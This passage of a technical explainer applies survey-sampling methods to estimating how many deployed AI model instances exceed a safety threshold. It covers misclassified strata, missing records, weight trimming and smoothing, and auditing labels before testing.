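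Errors in the other direction raise the variance much less. Suppose automated traffic puts 1,000 instances that belong in A into E, doubling E's size, and the developer still assumes that 40% of E exceeds. Some tests go to harmless instances, but the variance rises by only about 7%. The main danger is that lost events, deliberate splitting and outdated tenant sizes tend to put risky instances in lightly tested strata.

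### Instances missing from the frame

An instance that is not on the list has no chance of selection, so no weight can correct for its absence. If m is the missing share of the fleet, the average error of the estimate is

m × (p_listed − p_missing)

Suppose the list has the usual 100,000 instances but leaves out another 2,000, of which 10% exceed. The true share is 1,690 out of 102,000, or 1.66%, but the estimate will center on 1.49%, and running more tests will only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. If the developer knows only that 2,000 instances are missing, the true share could be as high as 3.4%.

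Lost events can put an instance in the wrong stratum or leave it out of the sampling frame. A developer who builds the frame from accounts with at least one logged event will miss every instance whose events were all lost. It is safer to start from the system that stores the memories and adapters, since an instance can't work without them. The developer can then add usage data where they exist and compare the total with billing records.

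Duplicates cause the opposite problem, because an instance listed twice counts twice in the estimate on average. The developer should remove duplicates before the draw and halve the weight of any duplicated instance it discovers afterwards.

### The temptation to correct a jumper's weight

During testing, the developer may discover that an instance sampled from stratum A belongs in stratum E. Its weight is 179, while instances sampled from E have a weight of 16. Moving it to E and giving it E's weight biases the estimate.

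In the example, the 1.57 misplaced exceedances that the tests find on average would count as about 26 instances instead of 280. The estimate would average 1,514 instances, or 1.51%, against a true 1.77%. The error grows if the developer also recalculates the rates in A and E and multiplies them by the recorded stratum sizes. Stratum A then contributes 0.2% of 70,000 instances again, and E 40% of 1,000, so the estimate omits all 280 misplaced exceedances.

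Using corrected stratum labels is safe in most clinical trials. In Thomas's simulations, estimated treatment effects were unbiased after correction even when investigators had entered the wrong stratum for 15% of patients in one group and 30% in the other. But Thomas assumes that the planned split between treatments is the same in every stratum, so a patient in the wrong stratum still has the intended chance of each treatment. In a fleet under Neyman allocation, an instance recorded in E is about eleven times as likely to be tested as one recorded in A. Under proportional allocation all weights are equal, so moving a misclassified instance to its correct stratum would not change its weight.

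A developer can properly use corrected labels to reweight its sample, a method called post-stratification, if it obtains them for the whole fleet, including the instances it did not test. *Conditional inference with a complex sampling* (Coquet and Lesage, 2012) gives the example of a random sample of 100 from a population of 200 that happens to contain 20 men and 80 women. If the statistician later learns that the population has 100 of each, each man should have a weight of 5 and each woman 1.25, instead of 2 for everyone. To do the same for stratum E, the developer would need to know that 1,700 instances truly belong in it. It could then scale the original weights of the tested instances that truly belong there so that they add up to 1,700.

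Coquet and Lesage also simulated a stratum jumper. They sampled 400 of 10,000 firms recorded as small and 20 of 100 recorded as large, so the weights were 25 and 5. One firm recorded as small was really large, and they kept drawing samples until one included it. The true average of a survey variable among the large firms was 2,606, but the estimate with the original weights was 3,357.

To correct it, they used each firm's turnover, which becomes known for the whole population after the survey. The sample had overestimated average turnover too, so they drew a million new samples by computer and kept the 5% that overestimated it by a similar amount. The jumper was in 55% of those, so they gave it a weight of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The new estimate was 2,649.

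The correction worked well in this case, but their population had only one jumper, which the original weight of 25 counted as 25 firms. The invented fleet has 700 jumpers, and each one found in testing does represent about 179 others. A developer who finds one jumper in 392 tests cannot tell which situation applies, because the 95% interval for the number of jumpers in A would run from about 5 to 990. Coquet and Lesage knew every firm's turnover, and a developer would need equally complete data to make the same correction.

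The developer should also avoid checking labels only when a result is surprising. If it investigates only the exceedances in A and removes any that are jumpers, it will remove no passes, and the estimate will be too low. Before testing, the developer should decide which labels it will check and commit to keeping the original weights.

### Estimates for the true groups

Corrected labels are still useful for reporting results by group. To estimate the exceedance rate among all instances that truly belong in E, the developer uses the tested ones from every recorded stratum and keeps their original weights. In the example, this gives 61 instances with a weight of 16 and about four with a weight of 179. The standard error of the group's rate is about 11 percentage points, compared with 6 if there were no jumpers. The four jumpers account for nearly 90% of the variance.

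Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021) studied this problem by simulation in *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys in the Presence of Stratum Jumpers and Nonresponse*. They note that stratum jumpers can make the weights vary enormously and the estimates skewed, especially in groups with few observations. When most firms responded, the usual estimate, with weights adjusted for non-response, performed satisfactorily in every scenario. When few responded, it unexpectedly performed better as the share of jumpers in the group increased.

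They also tested estimates with smoothed weights. These worked well when the weights were non-informative, that is, when they carried no extra information about the outcome. When the weights were informative, smoothing could cause a marked bias at any response rate. In a fleet, the weights would be informative if jumpers exceeded more or less often than other instances in their true stratum. Deliberate splitting could easily have that effect, because people who hide their usage may have the most dangerous instances.

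### Trimming and smoothing weights

Weight trimming caps the largest weights at a chosen limit, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias. Favre Martinoz and colleagues discuss a related method, winsorization, which can reduce a large value as well as a large weight. In a fleet the value is never more than 1, so only the weight can be a problem.

If the developer trims only the weights of jumpers, a limit of about 110 gives the smallest mean squared error in the example. This limit reduces the typical error from 0.33 to 0.30 percentage points, but it makes the estimate about 110 instances too low on average. The developer could not calculate this limit in practice, because it depends on the number of misplaced exceedances. A limit of 16, which gives jumpers E's weight, produces a higher mean squared error than no trimming. Favre Martinoz and colleagues also warn that a badly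 chosen limit can make the error larger. They propose a rule that limits the influence of the most influential unit in the sample and does not require data from earlier surveys.

Trimming all large weights in a stratified fleet would be a serious mistake. A common procedure caps every weight above a limit and scales up the rest so that the total still equals the population. A cap of 100 would reduce all 392 weights in stratum A and double the weights in the other strata, where almost all the observed exceedances are. Even with perfect labels, this would raise the estimate from 1,490 to about 2,800 instances.

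Trimming separately for each domain can also make the sum of the estimates far off, because each domain's estimate is biased, usually in the same direction. Favre Martinoz and colleagues therefore calculate a separate estimate for the whole population and adjust the domain estimates to agree with it.

Weight smoothing replaces a unit's weight with an average over similar units. *A New Approach to Weighting and Inference for Samples Drawn From a Finite Population* (Beaumont, 2009) illustrates this with a sample of 50 firms. Nine large firms each have a weight of 1, and 40 small firms each have a weight of 31. The remaining firm is large but has a weight of 31 because the frame listed it as small. The average weight of the ten large firms is 4, so the misclassified firm's weight falls from 31 to 4. The other nine can also move to 4, or stay at 1 under an optional constraint.

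The manual page for the R function *smooth.strat.jump* (Zardetto, 2024) describes two versions of weight smoothing. The default changes only the jumpers' weights. The other follows Beaumont's constrained version and smooths every weight except the smallest in each true stratum. Both then rescale all the weights to keep their original total. Zardetto warns that neither guarantees an unbiased estimate and advises adjusting the smoothed weights to more recent outside data. The function does not smooth weights twice, to discourage cosmetic adjustments.

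The next table applies these methods to the 700 misplaced instances. The average weight in the true stratum E is about 26.

| Treatment | Weight of a jumper | Average estimate (true total 1,769) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 179 | 1,769 |
| Stratum E's weight | 16 | 1,514 |
| Smoothing, changing only the jumpers | 26 | 1,539 |
| Smoothing all weights in the true stratum | 26 | 1,769 |

Both versions in the R function give about 1,539 here, because the instances sampled from E have the smallest weight in their group and so keep it. Full smoothing restores the total by raising their weights from 16 to 26, and it reduces the standard error from 0.33 to about 0.30 percentage points. But it is unbiased only because the example assumes that jumpers exceed as often as the rest of E. If 80% of jumpers exceeded, full smoothing would miss about 240 of their 560 exceedances.

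Beaumont's simulations show how sensitive the results are to this assumption. They used samples of 500 from a population of 50,000 units, with weights determined by a size variable. Giving every unit the same weight reduced the mean squared error by 55% when the outcome was unrelated to size. With a correlation of only 0.01, equal weighting produced a bias of 12% and raised the mean squared error by 45%. With a correlation of 0.8, the bias was 73%. Smoothing with a statistical model of the weights gave a bias of 2–3% and a smaller mean squared error than the original weights at all three correlations.

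In a real survey of Canadian employers, smoothing the weights reduced the estimated error by 27–69% for four variables but made it about 2.5 times as large for the fifth. Capping the weights increased the error for all five, by 8–56%. Beaumont argues that capping changes only a few weights and that a large weight is not necessarily a problem. The original weights are the best default for a fleet-wide safety estimate. A developer can report a smoothed estimate as well, but the main figure should not come from a method that may hide exceedances.

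### Planning for wrong labels

The developer can also prepare for wrong labels when it designs the sample. Rivest proposes two models of how the variable used for stratifying, X, might differ from the variable the survey measures, Y. The log-linear model assumes that all units deviate somewhat:

log Y = α + β log X + error

The random replacement model describes stratum jumpers. The true value Y equals X for most units, but with a small probability ε it is an unrelated draw from the whole population.

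Rivest tested both models on the Swedish municipalities, with a target coefficient of variation of 5% for tax revenue. Ignoring the mismatch gave a sample of 19 and a coefficient of 7.3% or 8.3%, depending on the allocation rule. The log-linear model raised the sample to 28 and reduced the coefficient to 5.7%. The replacement model, with ε set at 2%, required 37 municipalities and gave a coefficient of 5.5%. It fitted these data less well, since most municipalities deviated a little and few had changed completely.

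A simpler approach did equally well in one comparison. Rivest ran the original algorithm with a stricter target of 3.6%, which also gave a sample of 28 and a coefficient of 5.7%. In later work on the same data, Baillargeon and Rivest fitted the log-linear model after setting aside 18 unusual municipalities. Their three designs then met the 5% target, but allowing for the mismatch increased the samples from 19–24 units to 34–40, or by about 70–90%.

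The log-linear model does not suit an outcome of 0 or 1, but the replacement model does. If a share ε of the fleet's labels are shuffled at random, the exceedance rate in each stratum moves toward the fleet's average:

p_h(new) = (1 − ε)p_h + εp

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for 1,000 tests of the invented fleet. The allocations are the ones planned for correct labels. Many shuffled labels are still correct by chance, so fewer instances are in the wrong stratum than have shuffled labels.

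| Labels shuffled | Instances in the wrong stratum | Neyman | Half proportional, half Neyman | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.351 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.265 | 0.274 | 0.354 |
| 20% | 9% | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.362 |
| 50% | 23% | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.374 |

The half-and-half mixture beats Neyman allocation once about 7% of instances are in the wrong stratum, a rate within the range Favre Martinoz and colleagues give for business surveys. Fully proportional allocation has no advantage even when half the labels are shuffled. The developer should therefore move partway back toward proportional allocation when its labels are poor, and all the way only if they are nearly worthless.

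Random shuffling raises the variance by only 12% when 2% of instances are in the wrong stratum. The 700 misplaced instances are just 0.7% of the fleet, but they raise the variance by nearly 80% because they are all risky instances in the most lightly tested stratum.

A minimum sampling fraction protects against misplaced instances. Neyman allocation tests 0.56% of the instances in A. If the developer requires at least 0.75% in every stratum, A gets 525 tests and the weight of each tested instance falls from 179 to 133. This raises the variance by about 7% if all the labels are correct and lowers it by about 7% if A contains the 700 misplaced instances. The chance of missing all of the exceedances among those 700 falls from 21% to 12%.

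Bocci and Beaumont (2006), in *Dealing with the Problem of Combined Reports at the Sampling Design Stage*, tried minimum sampling fractions of 0.1–0.6% for part of the same survey of Canadian employers, partly to limit the effect of jumpers. They chose 0.3%, which keeps weights below about 333, but found no appreciable gain beyond limiting the weights. A new design can also create large weights. To avoid employers with several locations, they planned to sample only three from each stratum of such employers, and any one employer's largest possible influence on the revenue estimate for Ontario's retail sector then tripled.

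### Checking labels before testing

The most direct fix is to audit the labels. A reviewer or a more careful classifier examines the memory, adapter and connected tools of each instance in a random subsample and decides which stratum the instance belongs in. If 1% of the instances in A are misplaced, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a check costs 2% as much as a full test, 300 checks cost as much as six tests.

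When a small audit finds a problem, a larger one can improve the sample. Suppose the developer checks 5,000 random instances from A, which uses the budget for 100 tests, and finds that 50 belong in E. It tests all 50 of these and 300 of the other 4,950, and uses the remaining 550 tests on the other strata. The standard error is then about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the same total budget without the audit.

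Each of the 50 instances has a valid weight of 14, because the audit selected one in 14 from A and the developer tested every misplaced instance it found. The weight is lower because the chance of selection was higher. If A contained no misplaced instances, the audit would have been wasted and the variance would be about 11% higher than planned. These figures assume that a check always identifies the true stratum.

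The developer cannot audit instances whose data it may not read, so instances under no-retention contracts belong in the separate stratum for missing records. The developer should assume a fairly high exceedance rate there when it allocates tests. For a stratum of 2,000 such instances, an assumed rate of 10% would give it about 70 of the 1,000 tests. If these instances turned out to be as safe as those in A, the variance for the fleet would be about 6% higher than if the developer had known this when allocating tests. If the contract also rules out testing, the developer should report the number of untested instances and a worst case with a 100% exceedance rate among them.

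Some faults are easier to prevent than to repair. The developer can refresh the records immediately before the draw, copy the sampled instances on the same day and check for app versions that have stopped reporting. To account for users who deliberately split their usage, it can look for accounts that share a payment method or device and combine their usage before assigning strata. Each account would remain a separate instance on the list, but ten lightly used accounts belonging to one heavy user would go into a heavy-use stratum.
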